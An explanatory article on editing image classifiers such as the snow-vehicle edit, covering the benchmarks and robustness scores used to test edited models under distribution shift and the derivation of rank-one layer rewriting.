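# How edited image classifiers perform under distribution shift

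## What does it mean to edit an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "police van" or "snowplow". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, in which an algorithm repeatedly runs labelled pictures through the network, measures the error in the answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A model edit is a small change to the trained model that alters its behaviour on a stated kind of input and should leave its other behaviour unchanged.

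Later papers keep returning to the example of vehicles on snow. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Vehicles in heavy snow are rare there, and the network often misclassified them. The researchers changed the weights of a single layer so that its output for a snowy road came close to its output for an ordinary one. They needed only one doctored photograph of a police van to specify the change, which also improved the network's predictions for other classes of vehicle.

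Editing an image classifier produces a new version of the classifier and leaves the pictures that people later feed to it unchanged. Image editing, by contrast, is defined in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) as modifying an existing picture to suit a user's intention while preserving the irrelevant content. The snow example can be confusing because it involved some image editing. Santurkar and colleagues replaced the road under the police van with snow texture to get a before-and-after pair, from which they computed the weight change. They then tested the edited network on real photographs of vehicles in snow.

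### From an image to class scores

Most classifiers have two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the layers, turns the image x into a list of numbers f(x), the features. The head turns the features into one score per class. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, write the scores as z(x) = Wf(x) + b, where the matrix W has one row per class and b has one constant per class. A class scores high when its row aligns with the features. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An edit can go into either part. Changing one row of W changes one class's score, while changing the backbone alters features that all the classes share.

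Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter gives a strong output wherever its pattern occurs. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, in which almost all filters cover 3 by 3 pixels. Two such layers in a row cover 5 by 5 pixels, and three cover 7 by 7. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers, with five pooling steps among them that each keep only the largest value in every 2 by 2 window, and then three fully connected layers that end in 1,000 class scores. It has 138 million weights. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors on ImageNet than one of 18 (28.54% against 27.94%), and also did worse on the training images. The paper's ResNet adds a shortcut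 around every few layers, so that a block with input x returns F(x) + x and its layers need to compute only the adjustment F(x). With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%. Editing a layer inside such a block changes F(x) but not the x that the shortcut carries past it.

Vision transformers split an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that converts each square patch into a vector with a marker for its position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network adds one extra vector, the class token, and passes the sequence through a stack of blocks. The Base model has twelve blocks and 86 million weights. Each block has two stages. In the attention stage, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, so information from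 one corner of the image can reach the opposite corner in a single step. The feed-forward stage works on each vector separately. In the Base model, it expands 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks them back to 768. Finally, the head computes the class scores from the class token alone. Most editing methods for transformers act on the feed-forward layers, as Yang, Huang and colleagues note in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024).

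CLIP has no fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Each encoder produces a vector, and training brings the vectors of true picture-text pairs closer in direction and pushes those of false pairs apart. To classify a picture, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence vector is closest to the picture's vector. The sentence vectors replace the rows of W, so the user needs no labelled pictures, and the procedure is therefore called zero-shot classification. The best CLIP model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's training pictures. Because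 anyone can write a new list of classes at any time, editing the image encoder also affects classification with lists that have not yet been written.

### Edits, retraining and fine-tuning

Retraining means training the model again from scratch, usually with more or better data. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on new examples. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while local fine-tuning updates only one chosen layer. Global fine-tuning, as Santurkar and colleagues use the term, updates the chosen layer and every layer between it and the output.

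*Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) also uses "global" for training every layer from the first *up to* the chosen one, when the goal is to make two images, say a car on asphalt and the same car on snow, produce the same output at that layer. If those outputs match, so do the outputs of all later layers and the predicted class. This fine-tuning requires only the pair of images, with no label.

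Researchers differ on whether fine-tuning counts as editing. Santurkar and colleagues treat it as a baseline that an edit has to beat, whereas Brown and colleagues list single-layer and even full fine-tuning among their editing methods. It is more useful to distinguish the two by their goals. An edit is meant to fix a narrow target without unwanted changes elsewhere, and plain fine-tuning on a few new pictures does not enforce that second requirement. Ropinski and Kranz warn that it can change behaviour far beyond the requested fix. Yang and colleagues warn that when there is only one example to learn from, a network with millions of adjustable weights can fit that picture without learning anything that generalises to others.

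Methods built for editing fall into four broad kinds.

- Closed-form and low-rank updates restrict the change to a simple pattern within a weight matrix, which a formula or a short optimisation then fills in. The snow edit belongs here.
- Learned updates rely on training beforehand. Yang and colleagues train a second network, a hypernetwork, that marks which weights to change for a given misclassified picture; gradient descent then changes them. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, instead train the classifier itself so that later corrections go in quickly.
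- Constrained repair writes the desired predictions down as conditions and leaves it to a solver to meet them. *CG4AI* (2026) applies the idea to an ensemble, a set of models with a weighted joint vote. Each misclassified training image adds a constraint to a linear program, and the solver has to find a combination that gets the image right.
- External memories leave the weights alone and store corrections next to the model. The editor in *ReasonEdit* (2026), for example, keeps its corrections to a model of images and text in a codebook.

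An external memory needs a gate, a test of whether a stored correction applies to a new picture. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (Kim and Do, 2025) uses a simple gate in a related method. The method adds a correction vector to a picture's features only if they are similar enough to the average features of the class in question. The main advantage of gated methods is that they leave the original model unchanged, but Yang and colleagues note that they handle large numbers of edits poorly and work only as well as their gates. Changing the weights removes the need for a gate, but every picture then passes through the changed weights, including pictures unrelated to the edit.

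### Why anyone edits

The usual first reason for editing a classifier rather than retraining it is that editing takes less time and computing power. VGG took two to three weeks to train on four graphics processors in 2014, and Radford and colleagues needed 18 days on 592 of them for the largest ResNet version of CLIP. Kim and Do report that some of their edits take under 1.5 seconds of training and a single sample. That figure leaves out the work of finding the fault and checking for damage afterwards, so the saving is smaller than it looks, but still very large. Outsiders could not repeat CLIP's training even with enough hardware, because its 400 million image-text pairs are not public.

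For smaller models, scarce data is a better reason to edit than cost is. Classifiers tend to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows show pastures. Santurkar and colleagues point out that it is hard to collect pictures of cows on beaches to correct this. They add that more data is an indirect remedy anyway, because models trained on carefully curated datasets still learn unintended rules.

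Other faults come to light only once a classifier is in use. Ropinski and Kranz describe three common requests: move a narrow concept to a different class, stop a recurring confusion between two classes, or repair a rare subgroup that the model misclassifies, such as sketches of one kind of object. Sinitsin and colleagues stress the need to correct errors quickly, because in an application like a self-driving car one error can kill people. Users of the same model may also care about different errors. A hospital may care most about errors on the disease it treats, and a driver in a cold country about errors in snow.

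### Distribution shift, and two questions about robustness

Several of these faults come from distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images used to train a model and the images used to test it. For example, a pencil sketch of a dog keeps the outline but loses the fur and colour. A blurred photograph of the same dog keeps the colours roughly in place but loses the fine detail. In a sharp photograph of a car on snow, only the surroundings are unusual. Kim and Do explain how such surroundings can still mislead a classifier. Training photographs show few vehicles in snow other than snowplows, so the network learns the shortcut that a vehicle in snow is a snowplow, and it mislabels buses in winter.

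Accuracy can also drop after deployment without a shift of this sort. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that broke while moving from one software system to another, for instance because the images arrived with their colour channels in a different order or because a converter flipped the filters. Such a model still runs and gives plausible but less accurate answers. The content of the images has not changed, and many of these faults have an exact inverse that restores the old accuracy, whereas a shift to sketches has no such inverse.

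An edit is often meant to repair the effect of one shift, as with the car on snow, but the repaired model will run into other shifts as well. Brown and colleagues distinguish the original task from the editing task. The original task is the job the model had before the edit, which in most experiments is ImageNet classification. The editing task consists of the inputs whose predictions the edit should correct. If the new shift after the snow edit is blur, the edited network can be tested on four sets of pictures, namely those from each task with and without blur.

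| | Sharp images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Photographs from all ImageNet classes | The same photographs, blurred |
| Editing task | Vehicles on snow | Vehicles on snow, blurred |

The sharp column covers what people have usually checked: whether the edit works on its own example (reliability), whether it works on similar ones (generalization), and whether it spares unrelated predictions (locality). The blurred column contains the two questions about robustness. One is whether the model's other abilities hold up under a shift as well as they did before the edit. Most of the pictures that test this are unrelated to vehicles, and many show dogs. The other is whether the correction itself survives the shift, so that the model still classifies a blurred bus in the snow as a bus.

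Brown and colleagues asked each question because of a different worry. One was that a highly targeted change might fit the editing examples too closely, so the correction would fail on pictures that looked different. The other was that the change might damage finely tuned features that the network relies on for all kinds of unfamiliar images, and a test on ordinary photographs could miss the damage. Either problem can occur without the other. An external memory whose gate stays shut for dogs doesn't change how blurred dogs are classified, but the gate may also stay shut for a blurred bus, and the correction is then lost. Full fine-tuning on many pictures of blurred winter traffic could have the opposite result, correcting the errors on buses but making the classifier less accurate on dogs.

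## Which test images and scores are used?

Researchers test edited classifiers on labelled images that differ from ImageNet in a known way, and compute scores from the right and wrong answers. They have taken most of the images, and several of the scores, from older work on unedited classifiers. Here, ordinary accuracy means the share of correct answers on the standard test, ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The test sets in the table use some or all of ImageNet's classes, or group them into broader ones, so an ImageNet classifier needs no further training to run on them.

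| Test set | Size and classes | How its makers built it | Kind of shift | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes | A repeat of ImageNet's own collection process | New photographs of the same kind | Somewhat harder pictures, by a disputed amount |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Google searches for "sketch of" each class, then cleaning by hand | Black-and-white drawings | Mirrored duplicates, some all-black images, one wrong class |
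| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Flickr searches for paintings, toys, tattoos and the like | Artistic renditions | Only 200 classes; overlap with ImageNet-Sketch |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images, 200 classes | A search for web photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong | Hard but unmodified photographs | Selection against one kind of network |
| ImageNet-C | 75 damaged copies of each validation image, 1,000 classes | Programs that add noise, blur, weather or digital damage | Poor image quality | Artificial damage; several incompatible ways of scoring |
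| ObjectNet | 113 classes in common with ImageNet | Crowd-sourced photographs with controlled settings | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | Doubts about some labels |
| ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge | Nine broad classes | Objects cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds | Background only | Coarse classes; unnatural composites |
| CNS-Bench | 192,168 images, 100 classes | An image generator with adjustable shifts | Eight styles and six kinds of weather, at five strengths | Biases of the generator |

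### Photographs and drawings

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of these tests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether years of tuning against the same test photographs had inflated the published accuracies. To build ImageNetV2, they searched Flickr for pictures from the same period as ImageNet's, gave paid annotators the original instructions and drew 10,000 images from those that passed. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of networks. The newest networks, which over-tuning should have hurt most, lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The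 Many Faces of Robustness*, cite a later re-analysis that found a drop of only 3.6 points after correcting for bias in the selection.

This dispute matters less for edits, because the edited and unedited networks are tested on the same pictures, however hard these are. Chance is the bigger problem, since Recht and colleagues calculate that accuracy measured on 10,000 pictures has a margin of error of up to one point either way at 95% confidence. A reported loss of half a point on ImageNetV2 may therefore be due to chance, unless the researchers also compared the two networks picture by picture, which removes much of the noise.

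Sketches are a much bigger shift. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to test how well networks classify images without colour and texture. They collected 100 black-and-white search results per class and deleted the irrelevant ones. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

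ImageNet-R covers a wider range of styles. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kinds of images this excluded, using search terms such as "origami", "embroidery" and "plush object". They restricted the set to 200 classes, partly because some objects rarely appear in art and partly to keep the labels reliable, since hardly anyone can tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier in a cartoon. They also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out mirrored duplicates, black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class. Because the two sets share drawings, an edited network's accuracy losses on them are not independent results.

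Because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, its scores should be compared with accuracy on ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.1% of ordinary photographs when it chooses among 1,000 classes, but 92.1% when both the photographs and the possible answers come from the 200 classes. Its ImageNet-R accuracy of 36.1% is therefore a fall of 56 points, and subtracting it from 76.1% would understate the effect of the shift by 16 points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) limits both the predictions and the comparison photographs to the 200 classes. For edited models, limiting the predictions can hide damage. If an edit makes a network answer "snowplow" far too often, and "snowplow" is not among the permitted answers, the restricted score will not reflect the problem.

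ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that neural networks tend to misclassify. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded tagged pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded any picture that their ResNet-50 networks recognised, or for which either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter. Limiting how often the same misclassification could appear reduced these to 1,452, from which graduate students chose 80 by eye. *Natural Adversarial Examples* estimates that people label about 90% of the set correctly. Many of the networks' errors come from an object's surroundings, because the networks associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds.

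The selection of images against ResNet-50 affects the scores. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Weaker networks score close to 0.5%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 200 classes. Above the bend, each further point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Both parts of the curve make edits hard to judge. VGG16 and ResNet-50 score so low on this set that their accuracy can hardly fall, so a tiny loss doesn't show that an edit was careful. A somewhat stronger network is on the steep part, where a small general loss could appear as a very large drop on ImageNet-A.

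ObjectNet tests classifiers on objects in unusual surroundings, using images that were not chosen because a network misclassified them. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it as a crowd-sourced set with controlled backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. Some of the labels are doubtful, but Taori and colleagues report that accuracy still drops substantially after accounting for them.

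### Corrupted, recombined and generated images

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by writing programs that simulate 15 common defects, each at five severities, and running them on ImageNet's validation photographs. The defects include low-light grain, camera shake, fog, frost on the lens and heavy compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these defects because the test is meant to show how a network handles damage that is new to it. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "noise" images contain a little compression damage.

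Some defects are harder than others, and fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For a defect c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average corruption error over the 15 defects, usually given as a percentage. Lower scores are better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, VGG networks with 11 and 19 layers score 93.5 and 88.9, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

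A network may have a low mCE only because it makes few errors on any kind of picture. To correct for this, the relative version subtracts the error on undamaged photographs from each error rate in the numerator and denominator. It therefore measures how much a network's error rises when pictures are damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, by this measure, robustness had if anything declined from AlexNet to ResNet, even though ResNet makes fewer errors on damaged pictures. The same distinction applies to edited models, because their accuracy on undamaged photographs can also change.

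ImageNet-C scores from different papers are often not comparable. The benchmark's creators supplied four extra corruptions beyond the main 15, and some researchers use 15 while others use all 19. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports plain mean accuracy over the 19, without normalizing by AlexNet's error. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tests random samples of 100,000 images. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the corruption often hides the object. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) warns that the code that generates the images also differs slightly between papers. Because a two-point loss can mean different things in different papers, an edited network can be safely compared with its unedited original only within one study.

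The ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge changes the scene but keeps the picture quality the same. Its makers grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, cut the objects out of their photographs and combined them with backgrounds from other pictures. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) gives the usual reason for such tests, which is that people still recognise an object when only the background changes. If a network fails on the recombined pictures, it must have relied on the background, unless the cutting and pasting caused the failure. The nine classes are also easier to tell apart than ImageNet's thousand, so high scores do not rule out confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of van.

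All the sets so far except ImageNet-C treat a shift as either present or absent, but a classifier may handle light snow and fail in heavy snow. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to produce gradual versions of such shifts. For each class and each shift, they trained a small add-on to the generator's weights and increased its strength in steps. They switched it off during the early stages of generation so that the layout of the image stayed much the same while snow or fog built up around the object. An automatic filter then removed images that no longer showed the right class. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining images still had this fault.

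A graded test can record the failure point, the lowest strength at which a network mislabels a given picture. Dünkel and colleagues found that failures accumulated steadily as the snow got heavier, but that most failures under the cartoon style came around one particular strength. The ranking of the networks could also change with strength. A plain vision transformer did better than its rivals with a light painting style but worse with a heavy one. Testing an edited network at a single strength could therefore be misleading about the edit. The heavy-snow images would suit the snow edit especially well because they could show how heavy the snow can get before the correction fails.

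Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the generator's training data may add other changes to the generated images along with the snow, so a failure is not always due to the shift under test. They also compared their images with real photographs of bad weather. A ResNet-50 did better on the generated images, and they attribute this to other faults in the real photographs, such as poor image quality.

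### What unedited classifiers score

A three-point loss is a thirtieth of the accuracy of a network that starts at 90%, but half that of one that starts at 6%. The table gives some starting accuracies from the papers that introduced the test sets. The comparison column uses the same classes as the shifted set.

| Shifted set | Network | Ordinary photographs | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
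| ImageNetV2 | PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | AlexNet | 56.5% | 12.0% |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | about 90% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-152 | about 90% or more | 6.1% |
| ImageNet-A | DeiT-Base | about 90% or more | 28.2% |

DeiT-Base has the same architecture as the Base vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but was trained with many more distorted and blended images, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead on ImageNet-A comes from the transformer design. Mixup, one of the blending methods used in its training, raised a ResNet's score on that set by about four points.

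CNS-Bench provides more recent figures, from 2025. Its main score is a relative corruption error like the one for ImageNet-C. AlexNet scores 1, and lower scores are better.

| Network | Relative corruption error on CNS-Bench |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ordinary supervised training on ImageNet | 0.926 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16, extra training on the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network | 0.686 |
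| ViT-B/16, first trained without labels (DINO) | 0.636 |
| DeiT3-B/16, a newer training recipe | 0.610 |
| VMamba, which replaces attention with a state-space model | 0.574 |

Four of the seven rows share essentially the same transformer design, yet their scores run from 0.610 to 0.926. An experiment on editing vision transformers therefore has to state how the network was trained before editing, because the name "ViT-B/16" alone doesn't identify a baseline. Architecture also matters, since VMamba did best among networks of similar size with the same training data.

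CLIP has more robustness to lose than any classifier trained on ImageNet alone. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) says the large CLIP model was the first of its kind to match human robustness across a wide range of ImageNet shifts, though with some loss of ordinary accuracy. However, *SwordBench* found that coarse noise in the style of ImageNet-C visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from the third severity level on. When researchers edit both VGG16 and CLIP, as Brown and colleagues do, the same loss in points can matter very differently for the two models, because VGG16 already performs poorly on many of these sets, while CLIP's accuracy on unusual pictures is one of the main reasons for using it.

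### Scores for the edit itself

An edit also needs a test on its editing task, such as the photographs of vehicles in snow or artificial pairs of an object and a style. The simplest score counts how many of the old errors have gone:

errors corrected (%) = 100 × (errors before the edit − errors after the edit) / errors before the edit.

If a network mislabels 40 of 100 images of snowy vehicles before the edit and 25 afterwards, the edit has corrected a net 37.5% of the errors. It may have corrected 20 labels and introduced five new errors. An edit that introduces more errors than it corrects gets a negative score. When the network makes few errors before the edit, one or two images can change the percentage a lot.

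Work on editing vision transformers more often reports three separate rates. Here f is the network before the edit, f′ is the network after it, and y is the correct label of a picture x.

- Success rate: the share of the pictures used for the edit with f′(x) = y. This measures reliability.
- Generalization rate: the share of similar pictures, not used for the edit, with f′(x) = y.
- Locality rate: the share of unrelated pictures with f′(x) = f(x).

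No single rate is enough to judge an edit. After an edit on a police van, a network that answers "police van" to every picture would have a perfect success rate, and a perfect generalization rate if all the similar pictures also showed police vans. The problem would show only in the locality rate. The generalization rate also depends heavily on which pictures count as "similar", because slightly cropped copies of the original photograph are a much easier test than pictures of other vehicles in other snowy scenes.

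Some researchers check an edit's effect on unrelated images by measuring accuracy, which can hide many changes in individual predictions. In an example from outside editing, Wang and colleagues took a trained AlexNet and trained it for five more passes over ImageNet, with a penalty for relying on small local patterns. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. Both versions classified the same 5,025 images correctly, but another 1,098 were correct only before the extra training and 1,617 only after it. The net gain was 519 images, although 2,715 had changed between right and wrong. A locality rate that compares predictions would count all 2,715 changes, along with any case in which one wrong answer replaced another, but it would also count accidental improvements as faults.

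For out-of-distribution (OOD) images, Brown and colleagues added two scores, one for each of the two questions about robustness. With Acc for accuracy, they are

original-task OOD penalty = Acc(edited network, shifted original set) − Acc(unedited network, shifted original set)

editing-task OOD penalty = Acc(edited network, shifted editing set) − Acc(edited network, unshifted editing set).

Both are differences in percentage points, and a negative number means a loss. Brown and colleagues use ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as shifted versions of the original task. For the editing task, they run the ImageNet-C programs on the editing images, because there is no existing collection of shifted images such as oil paintings of buses in the snow. Their editing-task penalty therefore measures how well a correction survives artificial damage to the image, and does not directly measure how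 well it holds up in paintings or new surroundings.

The two formulas look alike but make different comparisons. The original-task penalty compares two networks on the same pictures, so any difference comes from the edit. The editing-task penalty compares one network on two sets of pictures, so it includes the effect of the blur or noise, which would lower the accuracy of almost any network, edited or not.

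### Effective robustness

The original-task penalty is also ambiguous, because an edit that damages a network in general will lower its accuracy on both sketches and ordinary photographs, and the penalty does not separate this damage from a special weakness on sketches. Taori and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared 204 ImageNet classifiers. They describe two hypothetical networks, one that scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points under the shift, compared with five for the first.

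Their solution starts from a regularity that Recht and colleagues had found with ImageNetV2. On a graph with ordinary accuracy along the bottom and shifted accuracy up the side, the networks lie close to a straight line. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues give it as

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A network at 76% should score about 64.2% on the new pictures, and one at 74% about 61.9%. Taori and colleagues fitted such lines to 78 classifiers whose training had no special aim of robustness, after stretching both axes with the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)). The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNetV2 and close for ObjectNet. Effective robustness is a network's distance above or below the line:

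ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the accuracy that the line predicts. A network on the line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is.

The method tests whether an edit moved the network along the line or below it. If accuracy on ImageNetV2 drops by about as much as the line predicts from the drop in ordinary accuracy, the edit did general damage. If it drops further, the network lost something that mattered specifically for the new pictures.

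Effective robustness can be high even when a change makes a model less accurate on shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the shifted accuracy after an intervention minus the shifted accuracy before it. When the intervention is an edit, this is the same formula as the original-task OOD penalty. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading distortions had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For ResNet-50s, the same kind of training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. The networks had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they ended up above the line while getting more frames wrong. An edit could have the same effect, so a report of high effective robustness needs to include the raw accuracies.

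We can only assume that the line holds for a network that differs much from those used to fit it. Feuer and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on captioned web pictures, some with the captions, as in CLIP, and others with class labels that a program extracted from the captions. The label-trained networks were sometimes more robust when the pictures came from one source, and always less robust when they came from another. They conclude that a trend among low-accuracy networks may not continue at high accuracy unless the design, data, labelling and training objective all stay the same. The line may also not hold for edited networks, because it describes networks trained separately from start to finish, and a sudden change to one layer may not move a network along it.

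One simpler alternative is accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on ordinary images. Feuer and colleagues recommend this ratio only for comparing networks with similar ordinary accuracy, which an edited network and its original usually have.

Researchers have also used effective robustness to ask whether artificial damage can stand in for natural shifts, which matters for edits because the editing-task penalty often relies on artificial damage. Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports more favourable results. Training on heavily distorted pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8%, and results on artificial blur tracked results on 1,000 real blurry photographs. The two findings are fairly consistent, because distortions, paintings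 and blur all change texture, whereas the new photographs in ImageNetV2 have ordinary textures. Hendrycks and colleagues also found a shift that none of their distortions helped much with. Error rates roughly doubled when networks trained on North American shop fronts were tested on French ones. A correction that survives artificial blur will probably survive real blur too, but there is little reason to expect it to survive a change of country.

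### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They describe a network before and after an edit for vehicles on snow.

| Test pictures | Unedited network | Edited network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76% | 74% | −2 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 24% | 21% | −3 |
| Vehicles on snow | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Vehicles on snow, blurred | 35% | 60% | +25 |

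The original-task OOD penalty on sketches is 21 − 24 = −3 points, and someone who uses the network on sketches loses all three. Part of this drop may only reflect the two points lost on ordinary photographs, and how much depends on the slope of the line for sketches. If one point of ordinary accuracy normally goes with one point on sketches, the general loss explains two of the three points, and effective robustness has fallen by one. If it goes with one and a half points, the general loss explains all three, and effective robustness is unchanged.

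The editing-task OOD penalty is 60 − 80 = −20 points. This does not show that the edit made the network fragile, because the unedited network also loses 15 points when the same pictures are blurred. At most five of the 20 points are a difference between the two networks. Whether the edited network is more sensitive to blur depends on the measure. It loses more points, but it keeps 75% of its accuracy (60 out of 80), while the unedited network keeps 70% (35 out of 50).

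Editing raised accuracy on blurred vehicles in snow, the same pictures that produced the "penalty", by 25 points, from 35% to 60%. Most of the correction therefore remained when the pictures were blurred. A negative editing-task penalty does not by itself show that editing did harm. Judging that also requires the unedited network's accuracy on both the sharp and the blurred pictures.

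## How does rewriting one layer work?

The method behind the snow edit comes from work on image generators, networks that produce pictures instead of labelling them. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed single layers of such networks so that a church generator drew trees in place of domes and a horse generator put hats on the horses. Santurkar and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers a year later. In both cases, the user demonstrates an edit on one or a few examples, and an algorithm computes a weight change that reproduces it while affecting everything else as little as possible.

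### A layer as a memory

The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input vector k by a matrix of weights W and returns the vector v = Wk. Here W can belong to any layer, not only the head. Bau and colleagues call k a key and v a value, and treat the layer as a memory in which each key retrieves a value. The key for snow is the pattern of features that reaches the layer from a snowy part of the picture, and its value is the pattern the layer passes on.

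They took this idea from memory models that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described in the 1970s. To store a set of pairs in a matrix, one adds up one product per pair:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix. Multiplying the key k₂ by this W gives a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with k₂. If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, k₂ overlaps only with itself, and the result is exactly v₂.

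Keys of 512 numbers allow at most 512 such pairs, and the features in a trained network overlap anyway. Kohonen therefore accepted small errors and chose the W that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between vᵢ and Wkᵢ. In such a memory, a change made for one key also affects every key that overlaps with it. An edit usually cannot avoid these side effects, so it has to limit them.

### Deriving the update

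Suppose the layer should return a new value v* for the key k*. The new matrix W′ has to satisfy W′k* = v*. Among all the matrices that do, the best one changes the outputs for the old keys least, which means that it minimises

the sum over all old keys kᵢ of ‖W′kᵢ − Wkᵢ‖².

The solution depends on the old keys only through the matrix C, the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over those keys. C measures how strongly the features occur, alone and together, across the old keys. A feature's entry on the diagonal of C is large if the feature is often active and small if it is rare.

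Write Δ for the change W′ − W. Minimising the sum under the condition W′k* = v*, with the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The added part is a column times a row, so this is a rank-one edit. Putting the formula into W′k* = v* then determines Λ:

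Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The numerator is the change the user wants in the output, and the denominator is a single number. Bau and colleagues point out that the row C⁻¹k* does not depend on v*, so the key and the old statistics determine the direction of the update, and the desired value determines only how far each row of W moves in that direction. C is the same for every edit of a given layer, so it only needs to be computed once.

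The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

W′k − Wk = s(k) × (v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The edit adds the same vector to the layer's output everywhere, multiplied by a number s that measures how much the key resembles k*. For k* itself, s is 1. A key with s = 0 keeps its old value, and a key with s = 0.5 receives half the correction, whether or not its old value was wrong. If s is negative, the key's value moves in the opposite direction.

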